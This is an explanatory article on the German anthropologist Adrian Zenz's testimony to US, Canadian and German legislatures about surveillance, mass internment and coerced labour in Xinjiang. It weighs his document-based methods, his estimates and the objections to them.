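# Adrian Zenz's testimony to legislatures on surveillance and repression in Xinjiang

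## Who Adrian Zenz is and where Zenz has testified

Adrian Zenz is a German anthropologist who studies Chinese policy towards ethnic minorities, mainly by reading the Chinese government's own documents. Since 2018 he has testified about Xinjiang to committees of the US Congress, the Canadian Parliament and the German Bundestag. Xinjiang, formally the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region, is in north-west China and is home to Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim peoples. When the People's Republic took control of the region in 1949, Han Chinese, the country's majority group, made up about 6 per cent of its population. By 2018 their share was about 40 per cent, according to figures Congressman Brad Sherman gave in the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs* (2018).

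In July 2009 riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital. The sinologist Mechthild Leutner told a German committee that almost 200 people were killed and 1,700 wounded (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 66. Sitzung*, 2020). In a 2021 interview with the British academic Nick Megoran, Zenz said "hundreds if not thousands" were killed, but gave no source for the higher figure. In 2013 attackers drove a car into a crowd on Tiananmen Square in Beijing, and in 2014 others killed dozens of people at Kunming railway station and at a market in Urumqi. The government launched a "strike hard" campaign against terrorism in May 2014. Justin Jacobs, a historian at American University, told Congress in 2018 that the violence since 2009 seemed to have persuaded the leadership to settle its "Uyghur problem" for good.

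In August 2016 the Communist Party moved Chen Quanguo, its secretary in Tibet since 2011, to the same post in Xinjiang. Chen brought methods from Tibet, including dense street-level policing and the posting of officials to villages. Zenz, in *A Summary of Beijing's Policies in Xinjiang* (2021), describes Chen's first nine months as preparation. In spring 2017, the authorities began to hold large numbers of people without trial in re-education camps for political indoctrination. The government calls the camps vocational training centres and says they are meant to prevent terrorism. United Nations estimates put the number held at around 1 million, Owen Churchill reported in the *South China Morning Post* in 2019. By then, Chinese officials were claiming that most inmates had left. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), calls the decade of repression crimes against humanity.

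### From Tibetan job adverts to Xinjiang

Zenz, born in 1974, took a master's degree at the University of Auckland and a doctorate at Cambridge, according to the Wikipedia biography *Adrian Zenz*. His 2010 thesis was about assimilation and careers among Tibetans in Qinghai province. After this fieldwork, he turned increasingly to documents. He read official reports and public recruitment notices for all the Tibetan regions of China and found that a surprising number of the new state jobs for Tibetans were in the police. He had trouble publishing this obscure work until another academic, Andrew Fischer, began writing papers with him.

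Zenz began applying the same method to Xinjiang shortly after Chen moved there. In 2017 he found notices recruiting tens of thousands of police to staff thousands of new street-level posts and checkpoints. The next year he added construction tenders, procurement bids, budgets and state media reports, and used them to argue that a network of camps existed and to estimate its size. He later published studies of coerced labour and birth prevention.

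Zenz's affiliation changed over the same period. The House subcommittee that heard him in September 2018 listed him as an independent researcher. In *Stellungnahme zu den Fragen der CDU/CSU Fraktion für die 30. Sitzung*, a written statement to the Bundestag, Zenz (2019) used the same description and added that he supervised doctoral students at the European School of Culture and Theology in Korntal, which has ties to a German academy for missionaries. By July 2020 he was a senior fellow in China studies at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, and Canada's House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights introduced him by that title (*Evidence*, 2020). He now directs China research at the foundation, a Washington non-profit that commemorates people killed under communist governments and campaigns against communism. He has also returned to research on Tibet. China Forum's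 *2026 Agenda* (2026), the programme of the foundation's annual conference, lists him as presenting a report in November 2026 on the risk of state-imposed forced labour there.

### The objection of bias

Chinese officials and state media have long argued that this employer and Zenz's evangelical Christianity make him a campaigner whose findings should not be trusted. Zenz is open about his faith, and told Megoran that God "equipped and used me" to expose the atrocities. His affiliation with the foundation has been listed less consistently. At both of his Bundestag hearings, the committee named only the Korntal school, although his written statement for the second, *Stellungnahme zu den Fragen der CDU/CSU Fraktion für die 82. Sitzung* (2021), also gave the foundation. Zenz has also taken positions on policy. In May 2021 he told German legislators that it would be inexcusable for their country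 to play a passive role, though he reminded them that he was not a legal expert.

None of this determines whether a given finding is true, and the usual reply to the objection is that readers can check for themselves. In his 2021 testimony to the Senate, Zenz said he first establishes the general policy from official documents, then looks for evidence that particular counties, villages or factories carried it out, and then for statements by the people affected, which sometimes appear in propaganda reports. He compares different kinds of source with one another and with witness testimony. Most of the material comes from government websites or elsewhere on the Chinese internet. Anyone who reads Chinese can look up a tender that specifies watchtowers and barbed wire, and Zenz's religion doesn't affect its contents.

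The reply is a good one, but it covers less of Zenz's evidence than his defenders sometimes suppose. By 2021 he was also using two sets of leaked papers and about 25,000 internal documents obtained through local governments' social media networks, which an outsider cannot simply look up. Public sources can also disappear. Zenz told the Bundestag that Beijing had removed important population data from its recent statistical publications. Even genuine documents need interpreting. Zenz writes of "reading between the lines" of propaganda, and an estimate of how many people the camps held depends on assumptions that no tender can confirm. Critics would do best to examine these interpretations and assumptions, which a researcher's convictions could influence.

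Zenz has not always given lawmakers the worst interpretation of events in Xinjiang. At the 2018 House hearing, the chair, Florida Republican Ted Yoho, raised reports of new crematoria in the region and asked whether the world was seeing a repeat of Hitler. Zenz answered that he saw forced assimilation but no plan for mass killing, and that all of China was moving towards cremation. He also granted that China had faced a credible terrorist threat. His view of genocide hardened later, when he turned to birth statistics.

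Scholars with no tie to the foundation or to Beijing have mostly accepted the broad picture but been more cautious about its legal classification. Florian Jeßberger, a professor of criminal law in Berlin, appeared alongside Zenz at the hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 82. Sitzung* (2021). He said that the available sources did not allow a final legal judgement, but that crimes against humanity fitted the reports better than genocide did. Christoph Safferling, who teaches criminal law at Erlangen-Nuremberg, thought the reports described a systematic attack on a civilian population, and urged Germany to invest in open-source investigation, the kind of research Zenz does. Both doubted that anyone could prove an intent to destroy the Uyghurs as a group, which the legal definition of genocide requires.

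Norman Paech, an emeritus professor of law and politics at Hamburg, was far more sceptical and complained at the same hearing that the accusers mostly cite each other. He had a point, since another of the experts, the law professor Eva Pils of King's College London, wrote in a statement to the Bundestag that her account of conditions in Xinjiang drew partly on Zenz's research. Experts who agree at a hearing may therefore be relying on some of the same work. But Pils also used victims' accounts, research by the scholar Joanne Smith Finley and reports by Human Rights Watch.

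Some of the testimony given alongside Zenz's did not draw on his documents. Sayragul Sauytbay told the Bundestag in 2020 that she had been made to teach Chinese in a camp with about 2,500 prisoners. Olsi Jazexhi, a historian of Islam, toured Xinjiang in 2019 as a guest of the Chinese government and told Canadian MPs that the two training centres he visited were prisons. Leutner, who rejected the figure of a million detainees and defended the camps as centres for deradicalisation, conceded that they involved coercion and a closed, supervised life.

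### Where Zenz has testified

Zenz has appeared at ten or more hearings in three countries. Two were before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), a US body of legislators and officials that monitors human rights and the rule of law in China. The more recent of these, in April 2024, is Zenz's latest known appearance. In the written testimony for that hearing, *State-Imposed Forced Labor in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region*, Zenz (2024) argued that credible social audits (company-funded inspections of workplace labour conditions) are impossible in Xinjiang.

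| Date | Body | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2018 | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Asia subcommittee (US) | Internment of Uyghurs and US policy responses | Witness, with written statement |
| 18 October 2018 | Subcommittee on International Human Rights (Canada) | Situation of the Uyghurs | Witness |
| 17 October 2019 | CECC (US) | Forced labour and re-education | Witness |
| 10 December 2019 | House Foreign Affairs Committee, Asia subcommittee (US) | Human rights in China | Witness |
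| 20 July 2020 | House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights (Canada) | Situation of the Uyghurs, especially birth prevention | Witness, by video |
| 18 November 2020 | Bundestag human rights committee (Germany) | Human rights in China | Invited expert, by video |
| 17 May 2021 | Bundestag human rights committee (Germany) | Legal assessment of abuses against Uyghurs | Invited expert, by video, with written statement |
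| 10 June 2021 | Two Senate Foreign Relations subcommittees (US) | Atrocities in Xinjiang and next steps | Witness, with written statement |
| 23 March 2023 | House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (US) | Treatment of the Uyghurs as genocide | Witness under oath, with written statement |
| 30 April 2024 | CECC (US) | Forced labour and social audits | Witness, with written statement |

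Zenz's April 2019 statement to a Bundestag committee seems to have been written evidence only, not oral testimony. The committee took up the list of questions the statement answered on 8 May that year, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 32. Sitzung* (2019) names seven invited experts, none of them Zenz. In June 2021 Zenz testified to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London with no connection to any legislature. Three days later, he attached the text of that testimony to his Senate testimony.

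Elsewhere in Europe, legislators have discussed Zenz's material but, as far as is known, have not heard him as a witness. The European Parliament debated Xinjiang in June 2022, soon after Zenz had published a leaked collection of police files, as the South China Morning Post reported in *With Xinjiang top of mind, EU lawmakers urge more hardline approach*. Only members and officials speak in such debates. In Britain, the Foreign Affairs Committee held an inquiry on Xinjiang from September 2020 to November 2021. The publications list in UK Parliament's *Xinjiang detention camps* (2020) includes letters from retailers, universities and the Chinese ambassador but none from Zenz, and the known British sessions do not list him as an oral witness.

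### What a hearing can and cannot do

Witnesses invited by a committee usually send a written statement in advance and then summarise it aloud. They get five minutes to speak in Washington and Berlin, and the Canadian subcommittee gave them six, so most of the evidence is in the written statement. The statement by Zenz (2023) for the House Select Committee had twelve numbered sections, including a translated speech by China's Minister of Public Security.

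The question periods that follow are also short, too short for anyone to work through a set of Chinese budget tables. Canadian members had seven minutes each, including answers. In the Bundestag, each party group had two minutes to question up to two experts, who each had up to four minutes to reply. In 2018, Yoho stepped in to save time after Zenz's answer about crematoria, though Zenz said he had already finished.

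Zenz testified under oath to the US Congress in March 2023, speaking for part of a three-hour session, according to *VOC Testifies to US Congress on Beijing's Genocide in Xinjiang* (2023) by Zenz's employer, the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation. The foundation also reports, in *VOC Research and Testimony Cited in Policy Recommendations Report*, that the Select Committee drew on Zenz's testimony when it drafted proposals for Congress.

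Unlike a trial, a hearing has no rules of evidence and produces no verdict, and the committee decides whom to invite. The German panels included Zenz's critics, while all three witnesses on the 2018 House panel condemned the camps. A hearing may also have no effect. Raziya Mahmut, a Uyghur Canadian scientist, told the Canadian subcommittee in 2020 that its hearing two years earlier did not seem to have led the government to act.

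Any penalties have to come from governments or from new laws. In 2018 Zenz asked the US government to find out whether American companies were supplying surveillance technology that might end up in Xinjiang, and to stop such exports if they were. The government can restrict these exports through the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which exports of US goods and technology need a licence. Zenz also asked for Global Magnitsky sanctions, which are US asset freezes and visa bans on named people and organisations for serious human rights abuse or corruption. He expected these to be largely symbolic. The main instrument against imports at the time was the withhold release order, under which US customs detains goods it suspects were made with forced labour. Congress went further in 2021 with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which presumes that goods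 from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

Members of Congress had called for sanctions before Zenz testified. Sherman told the 2018 hearing that he and other members of both chambers had written to the Secretaries of State and the Treasury that August, a month before the hearing, to urge Magnitsky sanctions on senior Chinese officials. The other two witnesses that day, Jacobs and the Uyghur American advocate Nury Turkel, also asked for sanctions.

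## Surveillance and internment: evidence from job adverts and tenders

Xinjiang does not publish the size of its police force, so Zenz and James Leibold, a China scholar at La Trobe University in Melbourne, estimated it by counting the police job adverts that local authorities posted on public websites. Zenz's written statement to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in September 2018 consisted of excerpts from their paper, which was still unpublished. In 2023 he showed Congress the recruitment chart again, this time to argue that the hiring had prepared the ground for mass internment.

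### Counting the police

Zenz and Leibold divided the build-up into five stages.

| Period | What changed | Posts advertised |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–08 | Small force, while national strategy focused on the big coastal cities | 451 police officers a year in 2003–05, rising to 2,919 in 2008 |
| 2009–11 | Response to the Urumqi riots, mostly in cities | 17,352 security posts over three years |
| 2012–13 | Expansion into villages, especially in Uyghur areas | 12,030 security posts in 2012 |
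| 2014–15 | "Grid" policing and electronic surveillance | Nearly 6,000 assistant police in 2014, and the first video monitors |
| 2016–17 | Chen Quanguo's network of street-level posts | 100,680 security posts in 12 months |

Grid policing, which Beijing and Shanghai had tried first, divides a city into small zones and assigns people to watch each one. Urumqi had 6,281 zones, and an estimated 86,000 people took part, including volunteers with red armbands. By 2016 the city also had more than 160,000 security cameras and 1,000 staff to monitor the footage around the clock. Investment in information technology across Xinjiang doubled between 2013 and 2014, to 10.1 billion yuan, but that figure covers all communications technology and doesn't show how much was spent on surveillance.

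Recruitment was by far the highest in the last stage. The 100,680 jobs advertised in Chen's first 12 months were about 13 times the yearly average for 2009 to 2015. Some 86 per cent were for assistant police, who work on contract and in theory have no enforcement powers, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State* (2017). Most of the new assistants were to staff convenience police stations, small street-level posts each used to monitor one zone of a town or district. The government had built or renovated an estimated 7,300 of these by March 2017, and the centres of Kashgar and Urumqi had one every 300 to 500 metres. Zenz and Leibold had earlier given slightly different figures. In a September 2017 article for the Jamestown Foundation, they put the share of assistants at 95 per cent and the number of stations at 7,500.

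Job adverts record vacancies rather than hires, so Zenz and Leibold had to make several assumptions to estimate the number of police in Xinjiang. They began with an estimate of 1.75 million police in China in 2007 and assumed that Xinjiang then had 75 per cent of the national average per head, which gave 21,480 officers. Next they assumed that the authorities filled 75 per cent of the police posts they advertised between 2008 and August 2017, which added 105,029. They then subtracted 3 per cent a year for retirement, death and other losses. The result was 112,886 officers, or 478 for every 100,000 residents.

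A footnote in the statement gives the total as 21,480 plus 105,029, which is 126,509. This differs from the stated total by 13,623, about what losses of 3 per cent a year would come to, so the total appears to be sound and the footnote incomplete.

Zenz and Leibold miscalculated the national police rate when comparing Xinjiang with the rest of China. They estimated that the country had 2.625 million police in 2017, or 212 per 100,000 people, but with a population of roughly 1.37 billion, the rate is about 191. The error seems to have survived into their finished paper, *Securitizing Xinjiang* (2019), because Carrdus (2023), in *Policing East Turkistan*, an explainer for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, cites the paper for both 478 per 100,000 in Xinjiang and 212 nationally. Correcting it would strengthen their case, since Xinjiang would have 2.5 times the national rate instead of the 2.3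 times they claimed.

The estimate depends more on the assumption that the authorities filled three-quarters of the posts. In the statement, Zenz and Leibold call this conservative but offer no evidence for it. If the authorities filled only half, the same method gives roughly 80,000 officers, or about 340 per 100,000 people. That is still far above the national rate, although that rate is a projection from a 2011 figure, with an allowance for assistants hired elsewhere. The finding that Xinjiang became unusually heavily policed doesn't depend on the exact number. In the first nine months of 2017, Xinjiang advertised about 301 assistant posts per 100,000 people, against 7.4 in Guangdong and 3.5 in Zhejiang, though Zenz and Leibold warned that such adverts are scattered and hard to count.

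They also compared Xinjiang with Hong Kong, which had 409 police per 100,000 people, and East Germany in 1989, which had about 453. These comparisons were striking in testimony, but Zenz and Leibold said they showed only the size of the recruitment drive. The comparisons leave out the East German secret police and their Chinese counterparts. Carrdus notes that the Xinjiang figure also omits the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under military command, and the separate police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state-run organisation with its own courts and prisons.

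Many of the new recruits were Uyghurs. In three recruitment rounds in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83.2 per cent of those hired were Uyghur, though Zenz and Leibold did not treat the sample as representative. The jobs paid well by rural standards and required little education, and some recruits hoped that a uniform would protect them from persecution. Several informants said that superiors threatened to send recruits to a re-education camp if they resigned, and an assistant policeman described the same threat on a Chinese legal advice website.

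### What the technology could do

Chinese officials claimed in Xinjiang's 2018 work report that their new surveillance systems had "complete coverage" without blind spots, and the party's top security official praised the progress of digital policing. Zenz and Leibold told Congress that such claims overstated what the technology could do. The police still relied on large numbers of people to watch camera feeds, patrol the streets, check identity cards and search mobile phones for suspicious content, as several foreign visitors had told them. This also fits the job adverts, since a government with fully automated surveillance would have little need for tens of thousands of assistants.

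The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is a police database that combines records on residents from sources such as checkpoints, cameras and home visits, and flags people for investigation. Zenz did not name it in his written statement or his oral testimony in September 2018. Farida Deif of Human Rights Watch, who appeared with him before Canada's House of Commons Subcommittee on International Human Rights that October, spoke of biometrics, phone spyware and big data but did not name the platform either. Both committees therefore heard a good deal from these witnesses about cameras and checkpoints, but little about how the police used the data to choose whom to detain.

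Leaked documents made that link clearer in November 2019. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that they showed computers had produced the names of tens of thousands of people for questioning or detention in a single week. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication" in a reply published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). If they are genuine, as Zenz and other specialists believe, software selected more of the people in 2017 than his 2018 testimony suggested. Police still had to find and question the people on the lists.

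### Evidence for the camps

In February 2018 China's consul general in Kazakhstan denied that the camps existed. That May, Zenz (2018) responded in *New Evidence for China's Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang* with 73 government tenders for building or equipping re-education facilities, worth 682 million yuan (about $108 million). Reports of mass detention began in March 2017, and nearly all the tenders dated from then or later. Nearly all were for areas with large Muslim populations.

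Many of the tenders called for perimeter walls, barbed wire, watchtowers, reinforced doors and windows, and rooms for armed police. One required cameras that left "no dead angles". Others were for heating, hot water and toilets, which suggested to Zenz that existing buildings would house more people for longer. Some of the fortified sites were officially vocational training centres. Watchtowers are much harder to explain at such a site than cameras or a wall, which a nervous government might put around an ordinary college.

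Zenz told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the training centres were advertising for unusually large numbers of teachers who needed only a secondary education and good Chinese, whereas vocational teachers in China normally need a degree in their subject. The city of Karamay advertised 110 jobs in re-education centres alongside 248 for police. Kuqa county advertised 60 "education and training center" jobs in the same round as posts at its convenience police stations, and preferred applicants who had served in the army or police. Shayar county asked for degrees from some teachers, but in law or Chinese, which the camps taught as part of political re-education.

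Zenz and others used satellite images to check whether facilities had been built, since a tender shows only that they were planned. In Qaghiliq county, an August 2017 tender called for eight buildings with 82,000 square metres of floor space beside an existing detention centre. Images from 2018 showed new buildings on the site and the expansion of the detention centre from four buildings to 12. That autumn, journalists at the news agency AFP examined camp purchasing records themselves. They found that one county's vocational education bureau had ordered 194,000 Chinese-language practice books in a month, according to MCLC's *Cuffs, cattle prods, and textbooks in Xinjiang* (2018), a digest on an academic mailing list. So some teaching took place, as the government maintained, but the book orders do not show that attendance was voluntary.

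Some evidence came from interviews with former detainees rather than from documents. Deif told the Canadian subcommittee that guards had put one man in a cell two metres square, handcuffed him and made him stand for 24 hours without food or sleep. Human Rights Watch interviewed the man for *Eradicating Ideological Viruses* (2018).

By the time of that hearing, Chinese officials had stopped denying the camps and begun to defend them as free job training for petty offenders. Zenz told the Canadian MPs that a recent amendment to Xinjiang's regulations described the training centres as re-education institutions, a term the officials avoided. He also said he had counted at least five security cameras at the back of a classroom in a Chinese state television programme meant to show a benign school.

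### How many people the camps held

In his oral testimony to the House, Zenz said that the authorities had detained up to 11 or 12 per cent of Muslim minority adults in Xinjiang. This figure goes back to a document rather than to tenders or job adverts. *Newsweek Japan* published the document, apparently leaked from Xinjiang's public security agencies, in March 2018. The source, a television station in Turkey run by exiles from Xinjiang, put the number of detainees at almost 900,000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In 're-education' program, China incarcerates thousands of Muslims* (2018). At the time, the US State Department said only that the number was "at the very least in the tens of thousands".

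Zenz extended the leaked figures to the whole region and arrived at an upper limit of 1.06 million internees. He later explained in *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (Zenz, 2019) that he had assumed the authorities had interned 10 per cent of Uyghur and Kazakh adults in places where the two groups were a majority, and 5 per cent elsewhere, and had applied these shares to census data adjusted for population growth. These shares cannot average more than 10 per cent, so the explanation does not quite match the rate of up to 11.5 per cent that he had published in May 2018.

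The obvious weakness is the leak, which no outsider could verify and which came through a station with every reason to want the world's attention. Zenz had been careful in his May article, where he called the estimates speculative and gave a range that began at several hundred thousand. In his five minutes before Congress, he kept the words "up to" but mentioned neither the lower figure nor the leak. Justin Jacobs, testifying beside him, gave a wider range of several hundred thousand to a million Uyghurs.

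The Conservative MP David Anderson said that Canadian foreign ministry staff had also been very reluctant to accept the accounts as accurate, though they had told the subcommittee that something was going on in Xinjiang. When another member asked how to establish the numbers, Deif conceded that this was very difficult without access to the region and its files, and urged Canada to press for a United Nations investigation.

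Zenz responded to such doubts by looking for other ways to estimate the number of detainees. Xinjiang's 2018 budget included 1.59 billion yuan to feed people in the "vocational training" camps. At 11 yuan a day, the Chinese army's allowance for an ordinary soldier, that would feed about 395,000 people for a year. At half that allowance it would feed twice as many, and at 4.5 yuan a day just under a million. Former detainees said the food was poor, so the lower allowances are plausible. Even so, the estimate ranges from about 400,000 to a million depending on the daily allowance assumed, and local governments may have added their own money.

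He also obtained local government spreadsheets that listed individual villagers. In six villages in Yarkand county, 511 of 3,249 adults, or 15.7 per cent, were in a camp, a detention centre or prison. The share ranged from 8.5 per cent in one village to 28.4 per cent in another. Half of all household heads in the worst-affected village were in detention, but few young women were, although they featured prominently in official films about the camps. The spreadsheets are much stronger evidence than the 2018 leak for the places they cover. But those places were rural and overwhelmingly Uyghur, the main target of the campaign, and Zenz acknowledged that he had no comparable data for the cities.

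Zenz nevertheless raised his estimate. In July 2019 he suggested a "speculative upper limit" of 1.5 million, the South China Morning Post reported in *China calls Xinjiang camps training centres, but government's own documents say otherwise*. In November he gave a range of 900,000 to 1.8 million, covering everyone who had passed through any form of internment without trial since spring 2017 rather than the number held on any one day. Others have not always kept these qualifications. Carrdus, for instance, treats Zenz's upper limit as the estimate, writing of an estimated 1.8 million people held since 2016.

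Later evidence has mostly fallen within the range. The Xinjiang Police Files, internal documents published in 2022, indicated that the authorities had interned over 12 per cent of adults in one county in 2018. At that rate, the total for the whole region would be about 1.2 million people, according to *China waging a forever crackdown in Xinjiang* (2022). This figure is still extrapolated from one county, but it is based on police records rather than an exile broadcast. Zenz noted in ChinaFile, an online magazine, that estimates vary widely and rest on methods as different as telephoning local police and analysing food subsidies.

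Official statistics provide more evidence about formal imprisonment. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Analysis Finds 1 in 26 Uyghurs Imprisoned* used figures from Xinjiang's prosecutors to calculate a rate of 3,814 prisoners per 100,000 non-Han people. This is about three and a half times the national rate of El Salvador, the highest of any country. The figure covers only people with prison sentences, so it cannot confirm how many were in the camps, but it suggests that detention continued on a very large scale through the prison system.

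Some scholars dispute the overall description of Xinjiang as a security state. Sautman (2025), in *'Securitizing the Uyghurs'*, compares the social and economic position of Uyghurs with that of minorities and indigenous peoples in the United States, Britain and Australia, and suggests that China's main approach in Xinjiang may be development rather than punishment. Better incomes or schooling would matter to any overall judgement of Chinese policy, but they would not show how many people the state had detained, since a government can develop a region and run camps there at the same time.

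### Exports and the Entity List

Zenz's first recommendation to Congress in 2018 was that the government investigate whether American companies supplied surveillance or security technology that might end up in Xinjiang, and stop any such exports. Ted Yoho, the subcommittee's chair, asked what to do about companies such as Thermo Fisher, an American maker of genetic testing equipment. Zenz thought that some companies might not realise how their products were being used, and suggested starting with publicity before making formal decisions. Churchill reported in *US urged to use sanctions and block surveillance tech sales* (2018) that China's foreign ministry responded to the hearing by accusing the United States of interfering in its internal affairs.

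Congress was already looking into the matter when Zenz testified. Two months earlier, in July 2018, an export-control official from the Commerce Department testified at the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's hearing *Surveillance, Suppression, and Mass Detention*. Senator Marco Rubio had also put Zenz's May article on the camps into the commission's record. The letter that members of Congress sent to the administration in August also asked for sanctions on businesses that helped with mass detention.

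On 7 October 2019 the Commerce Department announced it was adding 28 Chinese bodies to the Entity List. Twenty belonged to the Xinjiang police: the regional public security bureau, 18 local bureaus and a police college. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

The listings partly met Zenz's request, but they came more than a year later and named Chinese buyers instead of investigating American sellers. In the official rule, the department said it listed the 28 bodies for their part in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. The rule does not cite Zenz. His work may have helped persuade officials that the detentions were real, but so may the work of Human Rights Watch, journalists and former detainees. His next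 appearance before the Congressional-Executive Commission on China was on 17 October 2019, ten days after the announcement, so it cannot have influenced the decision.

The listings also could not stop Chinese companies from selling their own cameras and software to the Xinjiang police. All eight companies were still on the list in 2025. The Commerce Department amends the list often, so their status in late 2026 would need to be checked against the current version.

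## Coerced labour: evidence from state policy documents

By the autumn of 2019, Zenz was studying where people went after the camps. On 17 October, he told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's hearing *Forced Labor, Mass Internment, and Social Control in Xinjiang* that the camps were only "one piece of an entire puzzle". He argued that the state was pushing most minority adults into some kind of involuntary work in the name of poverty relief. His evidence came mainly from official plans, subsidy rules and propaganda reports. He described three routes into this work, which he called flows.

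### The three flows

The first flow of workers came from the re-education camps. Officials placed detainees in factories inside the camp compounds, in industrial parks or in villages. The state paid employers 1,800 yuan (about $260) for each detainee they trained and 5,000 yuan (about $710) for each one they employed, plus a shipping subsidy worth 4 per cent of sales. One county commissioned a 335,000-square-foot factory park on the grounds of a camp to employ 1,560 detainees. Elsewhere, officials offered a company 500 detainees, accompanied by police guards, and free use of factories with security equipment already installed.

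The second flow was labour transfer, the state programme that trains rural people classed as surplus labour and places them in jobs. Zenz said that hundreds of thousands went through one to three months of training that included military drill, political indoctrination and vocational skills. They then travelled in large groups to their workplaces, often far from home, and lived in factory dormitories. He conceded that this might be less coercive than camp labour.

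The third flow took rural Uyghur women into village factories with nurseries for babies as young as a few months. Many of the women looked after children and elderly relatives and did not want full-time factory work, so teams of officials visited to "convince" them and their parents. Zenz also quoted a propaganda text about women in a textile factory. It used the Chinese Bible's term for "born again", and he concluded that the state equated forced labour with salvation. That is a lot to infer from one phrase, and the official pressure on the women is better evidence of coercion.

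Zenz was unsure how many people the three flows involved. He told the Congressional-Executive Commission on China that the total was in the millions if forced labour meant work that was at least "highly involuntary", but smaller if it meant only camp labour. Amy Lehr of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, testified that the government of Kashgar planned to send 100,000 "re-educated" people to factories. She said this was 20 per cent of Kashgar's Uyghurs, which cannot be right for the prefecture as a whole. Officials in the prefecture later reported placing more than a million rural labourers in work in nine months.

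### Paired assistance and supply chains

Under a policy called paired assistance, 19 wealthier provinces and cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, support areas of Xinjiang, mostly in the Uyghur south. They invest billions of yuan and encourage their companies to open factories there. Zenz said he had hard evidence that some of this money had built factories for detainee labour on or beside camp grounds. He concluded that "China's entire domestic supply chain is becoming tainted", and that even companies dealing only with eastern China could hardly avoid supporting repression in Xinjiang.

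Spending by Guangdong's government does not show that any particular factory there uses forced labour. Few of the transferred workers went east. According to figures Zenz gave in 2024, about 25,000 went to other provinces in the first 11 months of 2018, less than 1 per cent of that year's transfers. Cotton is a stronger link, because Xinjiang grew 84 per cent of China's cotton and much of it went to mills and garment factories elsewhere in the country. Lehr's team found that less than 1 per cent of Chinese shipments to the United States came directly from Xinjiang, but more than 30 per cent of American clothing imports came from China.

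Congress returned to the subject that December, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing *Authoritarianism with Chinese Characteristics* (2019). Opening the hearing, Brad Sherman said that forced labour had become entangled in Western supply chains "to a degree that we do not fully understand". In his written statement, *Social Control After Internment*, Zenz described the three flows again and added evidence about Huafu, a large yarn maker that had received about $71 million in subsidies from the Xinjiang government in 2018.

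Adidas had audited Huafu's spinning mills in Aksu, in western Xinjiang, and reported no evidence of forced labour or of government involvement in hiring. Zenz found Chinese media reports in which Huafu's training manager said that the local government sent workers according to the company's needs. This contradicts Adidas's finding on hiring, though it doesn't prove that the workers came against their will. Other reports described hundreds of Uyghurs in military uniforms at a staff training event. They also described an official scheme that included Huafu and put recruits through drill and "thought transformation". On its website, Huafu described idle rural labourers as a danger to public security.

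Huafu also sat on the council of the Better Cotton Initiative, which sets a widely used standard for sustainable cotton. When journalists asked about forced labour, the initiative cited an audit that Huafu had commissioned. The clothing company H&M bought Huafu yarn only from mills outside Xinjiang, but Zenz found that one Xinjiang county had sent 103 workers to Huafu's factory in Anhui, in eastern China. A company that avoided mills in Xinjiang could therefore still buy yarn made by transferred workers.

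### Why Zenz says audits cannot work

In October 2019 Zenz asked China to allow randomised audits of factories, villages and camps. He still favoured inspections after Nury Turkel, testifying beside him, said that no worker could speak freely, but by December he was calling audits impossible.

In his April 2024 testimony, Zenz distinguished coercion by an employer from coercion by a state. An abusive employer may lock workers in, withhold their wages or take their passports, and an inspector has some chance of noticing. In Xinjiang, he argued, most of the pressure comes before people reach the factory. Village officials have job quotas to fill, but they may never have to make a threat, because people know that the state can detain them or take away their land or benefits if they refuse.

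The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, treats work as forced if a person does it involuntarily and under threat of a penalty. Its best-known checklist has 11 warning signs, but the ILO designed these to help inspectors and police recognise possible victims, not to measure forced labour. Its less familiar 2012 survey guidelines apply the two-part test separately to recruitment, working life and the ability to leave, and a case qualifies if it meets both parts at any one of these stages. A woman whom officials had threatened into taking a job could therefore count as a forced labourer even if the factory paid her properly and did not lock her in.

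Zenz suggested checking for three things: a state policy that pushes particular groups into work, an apparatus able to enforce it, and specific signs of coercion. The first two do not prove much on their own, since many governments set employment targets and China has a large bureaucracy in every region. Zenz's theory also explains away much of the evidence that might count against it, such as contented workers or a factory without guards. Specific signs of coercion are therefore particularly important. Zenz says that forced labour of this kind is usually easier to assess as a risk across a region than to prove in an individual case.

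The ILO adopted much of this approach in a handbook it published in February 2024. The handbook covers coercive "labour transfer" schemes aimed at ethnic minorities, and in it the ILO advises researchers to study state policy and recruitment as well as workplaces. This gives Zenz's method credibility but does not independently confirm his findings on Xinjiang. Zenz had interviewed ILO officials in 2023 and criticised their earlier guidelines, and he says the ILO took some of the handbook's ideas from his research. The ILO's governing body has not formally approved the handbook.

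Zenz's main example of a failed audit was at Volkswagen's joint-venture plant in Urumqi. In December 2023 the company announced that an audit had found no sign of human rights violations there. Two Chinese lawyers carried out the audit, accompanied by staff from the German consultancy Löning. They checked the contracts and pay records of the plant's 197 employees and interviewed 40 people. But Markus Löning, the consultancy's founder, told the *Financial Times* that the audit relied mainly on documents, because staff who knew of a problem "cannot say that in an interview". Transferred workers often have contracts and receive wages, so these records could not show whether their labour was coerced.

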